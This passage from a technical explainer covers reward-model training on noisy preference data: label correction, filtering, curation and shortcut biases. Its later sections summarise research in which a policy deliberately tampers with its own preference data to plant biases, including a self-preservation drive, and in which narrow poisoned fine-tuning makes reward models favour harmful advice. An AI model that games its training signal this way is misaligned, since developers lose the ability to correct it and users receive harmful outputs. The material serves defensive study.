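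About 25% of the training pairs had a negative preference strength, even though the models had trained on those labels, and many others had a strength near zero. In one pair with a strength of 0.003, the user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and the two replies asked what kind of running and what kind of program the user had in mind. In a pair with a strength of 9.16, the user asked for a singer's home address, and the preferred reply refused while the other gave an address.

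To check the scores, the team had GPT-4 label the held-out validation pairs. They sorted the pairs by strength into groups of 500 and measured how often GPT-4 agreed with the original label. It agreed on 16.4% of pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% near zero and 95.6% in the highest group. The vote clearly helps predict which labels another judge would reject. But the validation set is a tenth of the roughly 170,000 comparisons in the dataset, so the lowest group is only about 3% of the validation pairs. The 16.4% doesn't describe the whole quarter of pairs with negative strength, many of which must be close to ties.

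A retraining experiment shows more clearly how far the bad labels extend. The researchers split the training data into ten equal parts by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each part alone. Models trained on either of the bottom two parts did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next two had roughly chance accuracy. The other six parts produced useful models, but the part with the strongest preferences did not produce the best one. The training loss on that part fell quickly towards zero while the validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning surface patterns.

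### Judging labels with models trained on them

This is circular because the judges learned what a good answer is from the labels they are judging. It can go wrong in two ways.

A model may memorise a wrong label and then reproduce it when checking that label. Wang and colleagues limited this by training for a single pass over the data. A developer can avoid it by training on one part of the data and checking the labels in the other. The GPT-4 check doesn't measure the effect of memorisation, because it used only held-out pairs.

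Splitting the data doesn't help with errors that follow a pattern. If labellers usually prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, all ten models will learn the same preference and flag the correct labels. Ten models are hardly better than one in this case, because they differ only in the order of their training data. The vote finds labels that contradict the dataset's general tendency, so it works best on scattered mistakes, which do the least harm. It also flags the consistent choices of a minority.

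GPT-4 provides a check from outside the dataset, but its labels reflect its own preferences. On the original validation labels, the reward models trained without label correction scored highest, peaking after about 4,500 steps. The models trained with correction were steadier across the original labels, GPT-4's labels and the subset on which the two agreed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected models had fitted the noise. This is plausible, but it means trusting GPT-4's labels over people's where they conflict.

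### Flipping, smoothing and margins

The simplest way to correct suspect labels is to reverse them. In the lowest validation group, this would raise agreement with GPT-4 from 16.4% to 83.6%. Near zero strength, it would lower agreement from 54.4% to 45.6%, so not every pair with a negative strength should be flipped. Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in each of the bottom two tenths and retrained on them. The reward models had previously done worse than chance, but after the flip they learned something useful.

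Label smoothing is more cautious. It treats each label as if it had a probability α of being wrong. Write *g* for the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. The loss becomes

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(g) − α log σ(−g).

Its slope with respect to *g* is σ(g) − (1 − α), which is zero when σ(g) = 1 − α, or

g = log((1 − α)/α).

The ordinary loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards grows, so a model that already ranks the pair correctly can still lower its loss by exaggerating the difference. With label smoothing, the loss starts to rise once the gap exceeds 2.20 for α = 0.1, or 1.10 for α = 0.25. Smoothing helped on the pairs with the strongest preferences, where the ordinary loss had overfitted, and on the pairs whose labels were probably wrong. It made almost no difference on ambiguous pairs.

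An adaptive margin asks for a larger gap where the ten models saw a stronger preference. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the strength μ outside the logarithm. There it is a constant that has no effect on the gradient, so it can't change what the model learns. The intended loss is presumably

loss = −log σ(g − μ).

If the current gap is 1 and the margin μ is 2, the slope of the loss has size 0.73, compared with 0.27 without a margin, and the model keeps widening the gap. If μ is −2, the slope has size 0.05, so a suspect pair has little influence. When the margin is combined with label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a gap of μ + log((1 − α)/α). One pair in the dataset has a strength of −5.86, which gives a gap of −3.66 when α = 0.1. The combination therefore trains the model to prefer the response the labeller rejected, much as flipping the label would.

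The team used the reward models in PPO without a KL penalty. The policy's KL divergence rose rapidly and erratically late in training with the uncorrected reward model and with the one that had only a margin. It rose steadily with the three that also flipped or smoothed suspect labels. The team used GPT-4 to judge the policies on 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones. All the modified reward models clearly improved the answers to the harmful prompts, but the gains in helpfulness were smaller.

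### Correcting for a known flip rate

Smoothing makes a reward model less confident, but it doesn't undo the effect of flips. In the earlier example, random flips reduced the gap from 2.20 to 0.85, and smoothing with α = 0.25 reduces it further, to 0.41.

If a developer knows the flip rate ε, a different loss recovers the true gap. Let L(g) = −log σ(g) be the ordinary loss when the label is right, so that L(−g) is the loss when it is reversed. The aim is to find a corrected loss, *a* for a label that says A is better and *b* for one that says B is better, whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label:

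(1 − ε)a + εb = L(g)

εa + (1 − ε)b = L(−g).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

a = [(1 − ε)L(g) − εL(−g)] / (1 − 2ε).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula for DPO under the name Robust DPO. With ε = 0.25, the loss is 1.5 L(g) − 0.5 L(−g). On data where A wins 70% of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20, the true value.

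The logistic function has the property that L(−g) = L(g) + g, which makes the two losses easy to compare:

smoothed loss = L(g) + αg

corrected loss = L(g) − εg/(1 − 2ε).

Unlike smoothing, which penalises large reward gaps, the corrected loss falls without limit as the gap on a single pair grows. Only contrary labels on similar pairs limit the gap. A large network that can memorise individual pairs may therefore overfit more with the corrected loss than with the ordinary one. The two coefficients in the corrected loss also grow in magnitude with ε, reaching 3 and −2 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5, the formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information.

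*The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation noise. Most of the error rates that Gao, Alon and Metzler collected are higher, but the flip rate ε should include only errors, not disagreement over close responses. Suppose labellers make no errors but choose A over B 83.6% of the time because the responses are close. Two labellers would then agree 72.6% of the time. A developer who attributed all the disagreement to errors would infer a flip rate of 16.4% and correct the preference for A from 83.6% to 100%. Training would then push the reward gap between A and B towards infinity.

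### Dropping doubtful pairs

A developer can also discard pairs that are likely to have wrong labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested when this works, using an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model. They sampled responses from a 770-million-parameter policy, labelled pairs of them with three kinds of noise, and trained the policy on the result with DPO:

- **Random noise** reverses each label with the same probability.
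- **Stochastic noise** follows the Bradley–Terry model, so labels are less reliable when the gold scores are close.
- **Gaussian noise** adds a normally distributed error to each gold score before comparing them, which imitates an imperfect reward model.

At equal error rates, the three kinds of noise did similar harm. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting policy by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still won more than half its comparisons at 45% noise. A stronger KL penalty generally did not help, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made results worse.

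The filter kept only pairs whose gold scores were far enough apart. At a threshold of 0.8, the Bradley–Terry probability of the better response had to exceed 0.8, which means a gap of at least 1.39. This removed more than half the data but consistently improved the policy under stochastic and Gaussian noise. In the summarisation task with 20% stochastic noise, a pair with a gap of 0.2 had a 44% chance of a wrong label, compared with 18% for a gap of 1.39 and 1% for 4. A threshold of 0.99 removed so much data that the policy got worse under every kind of noise.

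Filtering didn't help against random flips. These are as common among pairs with wide gaps as among pairs with narrow ones, so the share of wrong labels stayed the same at every threshold. The filter used only the size of the gap and did not check whether the label contradicted the scores. Wang and colleagues' vote detects such contradictions, so it should catch many random flips that this filter misses. The experiment also favored filtering, because the confidence came from the gold model itself. A developer would have to use an imperfect reward model, whose confidence is least reliable on the pairs it scores wrongly.

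Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, give a theoretical reason why clear preferences are worth more. They measure regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response that the reward model ranks first instead of the best one. A parameter *m* between 0 and 1 describes how rarely the best response is nearly tied with another. Up to a constant,

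regret ≤ (squared error of the reward model)^(1/(3 − 2m)).

For a squared error of 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.1 when *m* is 0 and approaches 0.001 as *m* approaches 1. Small errors in the scores don't matter if the best response is far ahead. But *m* describes the true preferences, so deleting ambiguous pairs from the training set doesn't make the remaining choices clearer. The theorem supports looking for questions with clear answers more than it supports filtering out ambiguous pairs.

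### Estimating a flip rate for each example

When flips depend on the content, a single value of ε is wrong for most pairs. Xu and colleagues showed the consequences by reversing labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, according to a rule based on features such as length. They trained 1-billion-parameter models with DPO and measured accuracy on clean test pairs:

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
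|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Corrected for one flip rate | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Separate flip rate for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, both fixed-rate methods were close to chance. The method in the last row uses logistic regression to estimate each pair's flip rate, and alternates between training the regression and training the policy. When the estimate exceeds one half, the loss can push the policy towards the opposite of the label. The test suits this method because the researchers also generated the flips with a logistic model, although they gave the estimator only the length features.

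Accuracy also did not reliably predict the policy's performance. On UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO with 40% of labels flipped still beat the starting model in 64% of comparisons, down from 67% without added flips. On another dataset, HH_Golden, its win rate fell from 87% to 27%.

Methods of this kind cannot determine the flip rate from the labels alone. If A wins 70% of the time in the data, the true preference for A could be 70% with no flips or 90% with 25% of labels flipped. To choose between these, the developer needs an assumption or extra data. Xu and colleagues assume that flips depend on a few simple features.

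Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, assume instead that similar responses deserve similar scores. Their method, SelectiveRM, learns from labels on single responses, such as "helpful" or "unhelpful". Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here one distribution consists of the labelled responses and the other of the reward model's predictions. Each training step works as follows:

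1. A frozen language model turns every response into a vector, so that similar responses lie close together.
2. The cost of matching one response's label to another response's predicted score is the squared distance between their vectors plus the loss between the label and the score.
3. A solver finds the cheapest matching that uses only a fraction κ of the total weight, and leaves the rest unmatched.
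4. The reward model trains on the matched labels and scores.

Suppose five nearly identical answers have four "helpful" labels and one "unhelpful" label, and the model predicts that all five are helpful. Matching the odd label to a nearby prediction gives a large loss, and matching it to a distant "unhelpful" prediction gives a large distance. With κ = 0.8, the solver can leave the odd label unmatched.

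The researchers set κ to 1 minus a noise rate estimated with Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels. The estimates ranged from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to 48% for SHP, a dataset of human preferences. The estimate for HH-RLHF was 39%, but it is hard to interpret. It covers 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons, which suggests that the program examined each response separately. A good response can be labeled "rejected" because the other response was better, so many of the flagged labels may be right.

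With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM raised R² on clean test data from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, a dataset of human helpfulness ratings, and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the HelpSteer gain came from leaving labels out, since doing so without considering similarity between responses already gave 0.279. The models trained for up to 600 passes over the data, which gives an uncorrected model far more opportunity to memorise wrong labels than the single pass usual in RLHF. In a 20-step GRPO run, the safety score of a 7-billion-parameter policy on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

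Although the paper presents SelectiveRM as a remedy for content-dependent noise, its experiments flipped labels at rates that depended only on whether the label was positive or negative. Much the same team ran the missing test in *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where a separate model's score for each response determined its flip rate. The paper also introduces a method that replaces assumptions with data, using a clean set equal to 5% of the training labels. A small network estimates two flip rates for each response, one for each direction of error. The method uses them to convert the noisy labels into estimates of the true ones, and adjusts the network until those estimates match the clean labels on similar responses. The reward model then trains with a version of the corrected loss that allows unequal flip rates. R² on clean test data was as follows:

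| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

SelectiveRM still performs well under content-dependent noise, where it outperforms CleanRM with a single flip rate despite using no clean labels. The main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on the clean 5% alone, so it is unclear how much of CleanRM's advantage comes from using the noisy labels. The gains carried over to policies. After GRPO training on PKU-SafeRLHF, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.794 on HarmBench with CleanRM, 0.727 with SelectiveRM and 0.665 with no correction.

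Neither method applies directly to preference pairs, and the CleanRM paper leaves that extension to future work. A developer with pairs could still carefully relabel a small random sample to estimate the error rate directly and see whether errors cluster on long answers or particular topics. Analyzing the noisy labels alone cannot settle either question.

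## Choosing the pairs: source, coverage and misleading cues

Correct labels aren't enough if the pairs contain none of the kinds of answer the policy will later produce, or if the better answer is almost always the longer one. In either case, the developer has to change which pairs the reward model is trained on.

### Curating 40 million public pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one of the largest efforts of this kind. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, selected 26 million, and used those to train eight reward models with the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

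The first stage of the selection relied on human annotators and produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. For each pair, a language model drafted notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what users would want from an answer, and how to judge this particular pair. Annotators then decided which answer was better. They had to look up factual claims in a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final choice themselves. The team used this "gold" set of human-checked pairs to steer each round:

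1. They trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and kept the checkpoint that was most accurate on the gold set.
2. For each gold pair, they searched the unchecked pool for similar pairs. If the reward model had ranked the gold pair wrongly, they took eight. Otherwise they took 8(1 − p), rounded up, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A pair at p = 0.6 brought in four new ones, and a pair at p = 0.95 only one.
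3. Several language models voted on the new pairs. Their prompts included similar gold pairs, with the human labels, as worked examples.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. The team used the language-model judges only on pairs whose label disagreed with the best reward model from the first stage. They also trained a second reward model only on human-checked pairs. They kept a pair only if its label agreed with this second model and with either the judges or the first-stage model. In an experimental variant, they added rejected pairs back with the labels reversed.

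The reward model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2% over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8%, though it scored higher on two of the seven, RewardBench (95.1% to 90.3%) and its successor RewardBench 2 (76.5% to 68.3%). Scores depended on the starting model as well as the data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 85.8%, while a Qwen model of the same size trained on the same pairs reached 79.3%.

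The gains carried over to policies. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training with the team's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered the average to 31.6, and training with the new one raised it to 40.9. The prompts came from the same pool as the preference data, which may have given the new reward model an advantage.

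### Quantity against curation

Liu and colleagues measured how much of this came from curation, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Each figure below is the average benchmark score of a reward model trained on everything collected up to that round:

| Pairs used | Start | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Curation by models only | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
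| Human-guided curation | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Human-guided, with rejected pairs reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not raise the reward model's score above where it started. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

Part of this gain comes from correcting labels. Reversing the rejected pairs added four points by round 8, and the filter removes wrong labels as well as unhelpful pairs. When people checked a sample of the second-stage decisions, they agreed with 86% of the filter's decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. For a filter built from two older reward models, agreement was 71% and 60% respectively. But the team doesn't regard every rejected pair as wrong or useless, and didn't study the pairs the filter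 discarded.

### Human labels and AI labels

In a smaller, one-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9. Human filtering gave the largest improvement, 2.3 points over the starting model.

Yet annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by just 0.4 points. That gain may be due to chance, because each condition used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had the drafted notes, and 3.2 when they had search engines and language models to help them check. The human labels that worked well therefore came from careful checking, much of it with AI tools.

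When the whole group of AI judges voted on the benchmarks directly, it scored 86.0%, close to the 88.6% of the best Skywork reward model. The group did better than the reward model on the two benchmarks that test objective correctness and worse on those that depend more on taste. The same judges curated poorly without human guidance, probably in part because, in the eight-round comparison, they never saw the pairs on which the reward model agreed with the existing label. Any error shared by the reward model and the dataset therefore survived. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may need less guidance.

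Cost is a reason to mix human-checked pairs with AI-labelled ones. In a budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human-checked pair, $0.05 for a guided AI label and $0.01 for a pair filtered in the second stage. A developer with $50,000 could spend half on 50,000 human-checked pairs and half on 500,000 guided labels.

Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that nobody outside the leading labs knows what balance they use. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many teams therefore use AI feedback or download a finished reward model. The largest recent human datasets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

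### What the open datasets cover

Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each popular open dataset. The best of these models, trained on a mixture made for the small OLMo 2 language model, averaged 69.4%. The model trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2%, and the one trained on HelpSteer2 averaged 63.6%. Training on all the datasets combined gave 68.9%, slightly worse than training on the best one.

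A dataset can be good for one purpose and poor for others. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. A reward model trained on 100,000 of its votes predicted other votes from the site with 69.4% accuracy, the highest of any model compared, but averaged only 61.7% over the seven benchmarks.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found a similar pattern when they trained policies on five open datasets with DPO. Training on a dataset of code pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 57.9% to 70.7% on HumanEval, a programming test, but lowered its score from 55.0% to 45.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. A Qwen model trained on the same pairs improved at programming without that loss. The broadest dataset, TuluDPO, gave the best overall average with both models.

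The team then checked each pair with FsfairX, an open reward model. In four of the five datasets, including UltraFeedback and the original HelpSteer, it gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. FsfairX makes many mistakes of its own, so the other 20–30% of labels aren't necessarily wrong. The team built a new dataset, UltraMix, by selecting pairs from all five datasets using both the FsfairX score and ratings of the prompts. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and policies trained on it did better on key benchmarks. Selecting on either measure alone was not enough. These results are for DPO, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the same pairs would train a reward model.

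### Why pairs from an old policy mislead

During training, the policy drifts away from the answers that labellers compared. Gao and colleagues considered this drift the main cause of overoptimization. Suppose the original policy rarely cites sources, and its few answers with citations are careful. The reward model learns from correct labels that citations are good. Training then produces a policy that cites something in every answer, sometimes papers that don't exist. No pair in the old data compares a real citation with an invented one, so the reward model scores both highly. Pairs sampled from the new policy would contain many such comparisons.

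On-policy data are responses sampled from the policy being trained. Lambert notes that developers use the term loosely for responses from the current family of models. Developers collect fresh pairs in stages, and Llama 2's developers did so 14 times.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested how best to use the fresh pairs, with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each of four rounds added labels for the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. With the first-round reward model, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its start. It stayed positive with fourth-round reward models, even when they had trained only on the latest pairs. Those models had no more data than the first-round model, so the benefit of fresh pairs does not come only from enlarging the dataset.

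Old pairs are worth keeping, since reward models trained on the pairs from all four rounds did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Restarting the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model each round also helped. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds, because the policy had lost much of its variety and the better reward model couldn't restore it. The models in this experiment are very small by current standards, but larger ones can drift away from their training pairs for the same reason.

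### How a correct label teaches a shortcut

Suppose every label in a dataset is correct, and the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that measures only length ranks 80% of the pairs correctly. If it gives the longer answer an advantage of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, its average loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores every answer the same. Judging substance would lower the loss further, but length is far easier to detect, so a model trained on these pairs may well base part of its score on length.

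Length is then a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with preferred answers but doesn't make them better. Testing on more pairs from the same source won't reveal the problem, because longer answers are usually preferred in those pairs too.

Lambert lists several other common biases in preference data, including formatting habits, flattery, and "prefix bias", where the opening of an answer has too much influence on the choice. Flattery is harder to deal with than length because labellers often prefer answers that agree with them, so the label accurately records a preference that the developer doesn't want.

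Better curation reduces the problem without any special method. RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors, includes pairs in which both answers have equally good style and "hard" pairs in which the wrong answer has the better style. The earlier 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 80.0% on the equal-style pairs to 54.0% on the hard pairs. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model of Liu and colleagues fell only from 95.0% to 86.5%.

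### Adding pairs that break the link

A developer can also counter a shortcut directly by adding counterfactual pairs, in which one feature changes and everything else stays the same. If two answers differ only in length and are labeled a tie, any reward for length raises the loss.

Writing such pairs takes work, which RRM (robust reward model) avoids by reusing answers to other prompts. It labels an answer to the prompt as better than an answer to a different prompt, however long or polished the other answer is. It labels two answers to other prompts as a tie, so training doesn't reward a preference for the longer one. CROME, a related method, changes attributes that should matter and trains the reward model to detect the change.

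*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a score instead of more pairs. The method, CARP, measures how well a simple program can reconstruct the prompt from the answer. Padding and flattery could accompany almost any answer, so they help less with this reconstruction than the answer's substance, which depends on the prompt.

The researchers collected four answers to each of 20,000 prompts and converted each answer into a sparse list of features taken from a language model's hidden states. They then fitted a linear map to predict the prompt's hidden state from these features. Answers to the same prompt share their substance but vary in length and tone, so these variations tend to cancel out in the fit. The squared error *s* of this prediction is low when an answer stays close to the prompt.

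With *g* again the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, and *k* a positive constant, the new loss is

loss = −log σ(g + k(s_chosen − s_rejected)).

This is the adaptive margin from the previous section, set to k(s_rejected − s_chosen), so a label gets more weight when the chosen answer fits the prompt better.

The reconstruction error favoured an original answer over a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. Between chosen and rejected answers it did no better than chance, so it measures something other than quality. The method had these effects on RewardBench, averaged over all pairs:

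| Reward model | Ordinary training | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 72.5% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| 9 billion parameters | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |

Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to the Bradley–Terry loss, which has no natural place for ties, so the comparison may understate RRM's performance. In a test on helpfulness prompts, they rewrote answers to be longer or shorter with the same content. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model favoured one length in about 75% of these pairs, and the CARP model did so in 52%. When the reward models chose the best of eight answers, CARP raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%.

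CARP's main weakness is on safety pairs, and it follows from the design. When a user asks for something dangerous, a good refusal departs from the prompt and a harmful answer follows it closely. Lu and colleagues switch the extra term off when the chosen answer fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one, but accuracy on safety pairs still fell from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller model and from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger one. The theory behind the score also assumes that length and tone are independent of the prompt, which isn't quite true, since people who ask for an essay expect a long answer.

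### Editing the reward head

A reward model's score is the product of two lists of numbers, the final hidden state *h* and the weights *w* of the scalar head, multiplied entry by entry and added up. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, use this to remove a shortcut without any retraining:

1. They start from pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" version that differs by one trick, such as inventing an authority or deleting necessary caveats. They keep the pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked version.
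2. They subtract the good answer's hidden state from the hacked one's and average over the pairs. The result is a direction for that trick.
3. They do this for the three or four tricks that fool the reward model most, and subtract α times the part of *w* that lies along those directions.

In two dimensions, take *w* = (2, 1). A good answer with *h* = (1, 3) scores 5, and a hacked one with *h* = (3, 2) scores 8. The difference between the hidden states is (2, −1), and the part of *w* along it is (1.2, −0.6). Subtracting that part once (α = 1) gives *w* = (0.8, 1.6), and both answers now score 5.6. Subtracting 1.25 times that part (α = 1.25) gives *w* = (0.5, 1.75), so the good answer scores 5.75 and the hacked one 5.0. Setting α = 1 only equalizes the scores for the average fooled pair, which is presumably why the best values for the eight reward models tested were all above 1, ranging from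 1.10 to 2.50.

The researchers built the pairs for questions on law, policy and compliance. Lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini wrote hacked versions of almost the same length. On the tricks it targeted, the edit raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by an average of 21.1 points. That gain was 13.7 points larger than the gain from the better of two fine-tuning runs that included the same examples. Performance on other tricks changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points.

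On the hard part of RM-Bench, seven of the eight models improved, but some scored lower in particular subjects, including one that fell from 36.2% to 28.9% in mathematics. The team also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so this isn't an independent test. They didn't train a policy against an edited reward model, which would be a more demanding test because a policy can learn tricks that nobody has listed.

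### When the policy writes misleading pairs

On-policy comparisons cannot separate two features that the policy always produces together. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy to exploit this limitation. When a prompt contained "can you", the policy wrote either a good answer that used the word "AI" or a poor answer that didn't.

GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the chosen answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. The labels were correct. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. Human labellers produced the same imbalance.

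The reward model nevertheless learned to reward the word "AI", scoring the version that contained it higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. PPO and DPO both raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. Best-of-n also amplified nine other planted biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation. When the researchers made the biased answers no better than the others, the bias didn't grow.

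Two mechanisms contribute. First, the reward model learned to favor the word, which affected even policies that had no habit of using it. PPO against a reward model trained on the tampered pairs raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 10.0% to 21.4% in one clean model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. Second, answers containing the word can be selected even without a fault in the reward model. Four independent reward models that penalized the word still selected such answers in best-of-n, because the policy's answers with "AI" were better in other respects.

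New pairs were slow to limit the bias. Hahm and colleagues kept the old pairs and restarted the policy each round, the method that had worked best in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. But the optimised policy used "AI" in nearly every answer, so both answers in a new pair usually contained the word and the label gave no information about it. The bias grew just as fast in rounds 2 and 3, and its growth slowed markedly only in round 5, when the policy's quality also improved more slowly.

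With PPO, RRM held the share of biased answers to 67%, but its policy beat the starting policy in only 70% of comparisons. InfoRM, which limits how much information about an answer can reach the score, held the share to 59%, but its win rate was only 64%. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the win rate was above 90%, but the share of biased answers reached 100%.

A natural remedy, which the researchers didn't test, is to rewrite some good answers without the word and have labellers compare the two versions. GPT-4.1's preferences suggest that the labels would be correct. But a developer would first have to suspect the word. The researchers' detector looks for prompts whose answers form two clusters with different rewards, but it has a false positive rate of 56%.

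When the researchers mixed pairs that linked "AI" with quality into ordinary HH-RLHF data, a 5% share amplified the bias about as much as the fully tampered dataset did. They planted all of these links themselves, so it is still unknown whether links between quality and an unwanted trait arise in normal training.

### A narrow preference that spreads

A small set of pairs can also change a reward model's judgement on topics the pairs never mention. Earlier research found that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code became harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) looked for this effect in two of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

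They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 pairs from a single field, medicine or finance, in which the chosen answer gave plausible but harmful advice. One such answer told the parent of a two-year-old that a first seizure with fever usually didn't need emergency care. They then tested the models on pairs from eight fields. A different language model wrote these pairs, so that a familiar writing style couldn't explain the result.

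Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs outside medicine. After fine-tuning on harmful financial advice, it did so in 97% of pairs outside finance. A control model, trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled better, preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs. The same harmful training pairs had less effect on the language model from which the reward model was built. Judged by the probabilities it gave the two answers, the language model preferred the harmful one in 25% of pairs before DPO and in at most 71% afterwards.

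The reward model's hidden states changed surprisingly little. The score depends on the angle between the hidden state and the head's weights, and an angle under 90° gives a positive reward. Before fine-tuning, sound answers averaged 77.9° and harmful ones 92.8°. Fine-tuning brought the two groups closer together. In the politeness control, sound answers still had the smaller angle, but only by 1.2°. After training on harmful pairs, harmful answers had the smaller angle, by 1.1° to 1.4°. Any narrow fine-tuning seems to shrink the gap, so even harmless additions may leave a reward model with less room for error.

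The problem would have been hard to notice on a standard benchmark. The altered Llama-based models scored 79.0% and 78.5% on RewardBench 2, down from 83.8% but still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9%. Their scores on its safety questions fell further, by 6.6 and 11.0 points, but they still answered most of them correctly. The models had learned to favour bad advice more than harm in general, and their new preference was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, where they chose the harmful answer in 17% and 37% of pairs.

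Developers who download a reward model and adapt it with a small dataset of their own are the most exposed to this effect. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against the altered models, so it is unknown how much of the preference would carry over to a policy.

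## Comparisons, ratings and tiers: what a scalar reward model learns from

When developers reduce graded preferences to a choice of the better answer, an answer that wins by fixing a typo counts as much as one that wins by avoiding a dangerous mistake. A reward model with a single output can instead learn from the grades, or from separate ratings of each answer, but the developer has to choose a loss that relates the output to those grades or ratings.

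### Losses for graded comparisons

Suppose labellers choose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and the dataset stores these grades as strengths *m* of 1, 2 and 3. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(g), ignores *m*. (As before, *g* is the chosen score minus the rejected one.) Two common modifications use it:

margin loss = −log σ(g − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(g).

The margin loss has the same form as the adaptive margin described earlier, but the margin comes from the labeller's grade instead of a vote among reward models. It treats the grades as distances, so the reward gap between the two answers should be about two points larger when one is "much better" than when it is "slightly better". The scaled loss uses the grades only to give stronger preferences more weight, so a pair of strength 3 counts as three copies.

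For a "much better" pair with a gap of 1, the margin loss has a slope of 0.88 and the scaled loss has a slope of 0.81, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary loss. At a gap of 4, the margin loss still has a slope of 0.27, but the scaled loss has a slope of only 0.05. The margin loss therefore keeps widening gaps that are already large.

A third option is to turn each grade into a probability *p* and use

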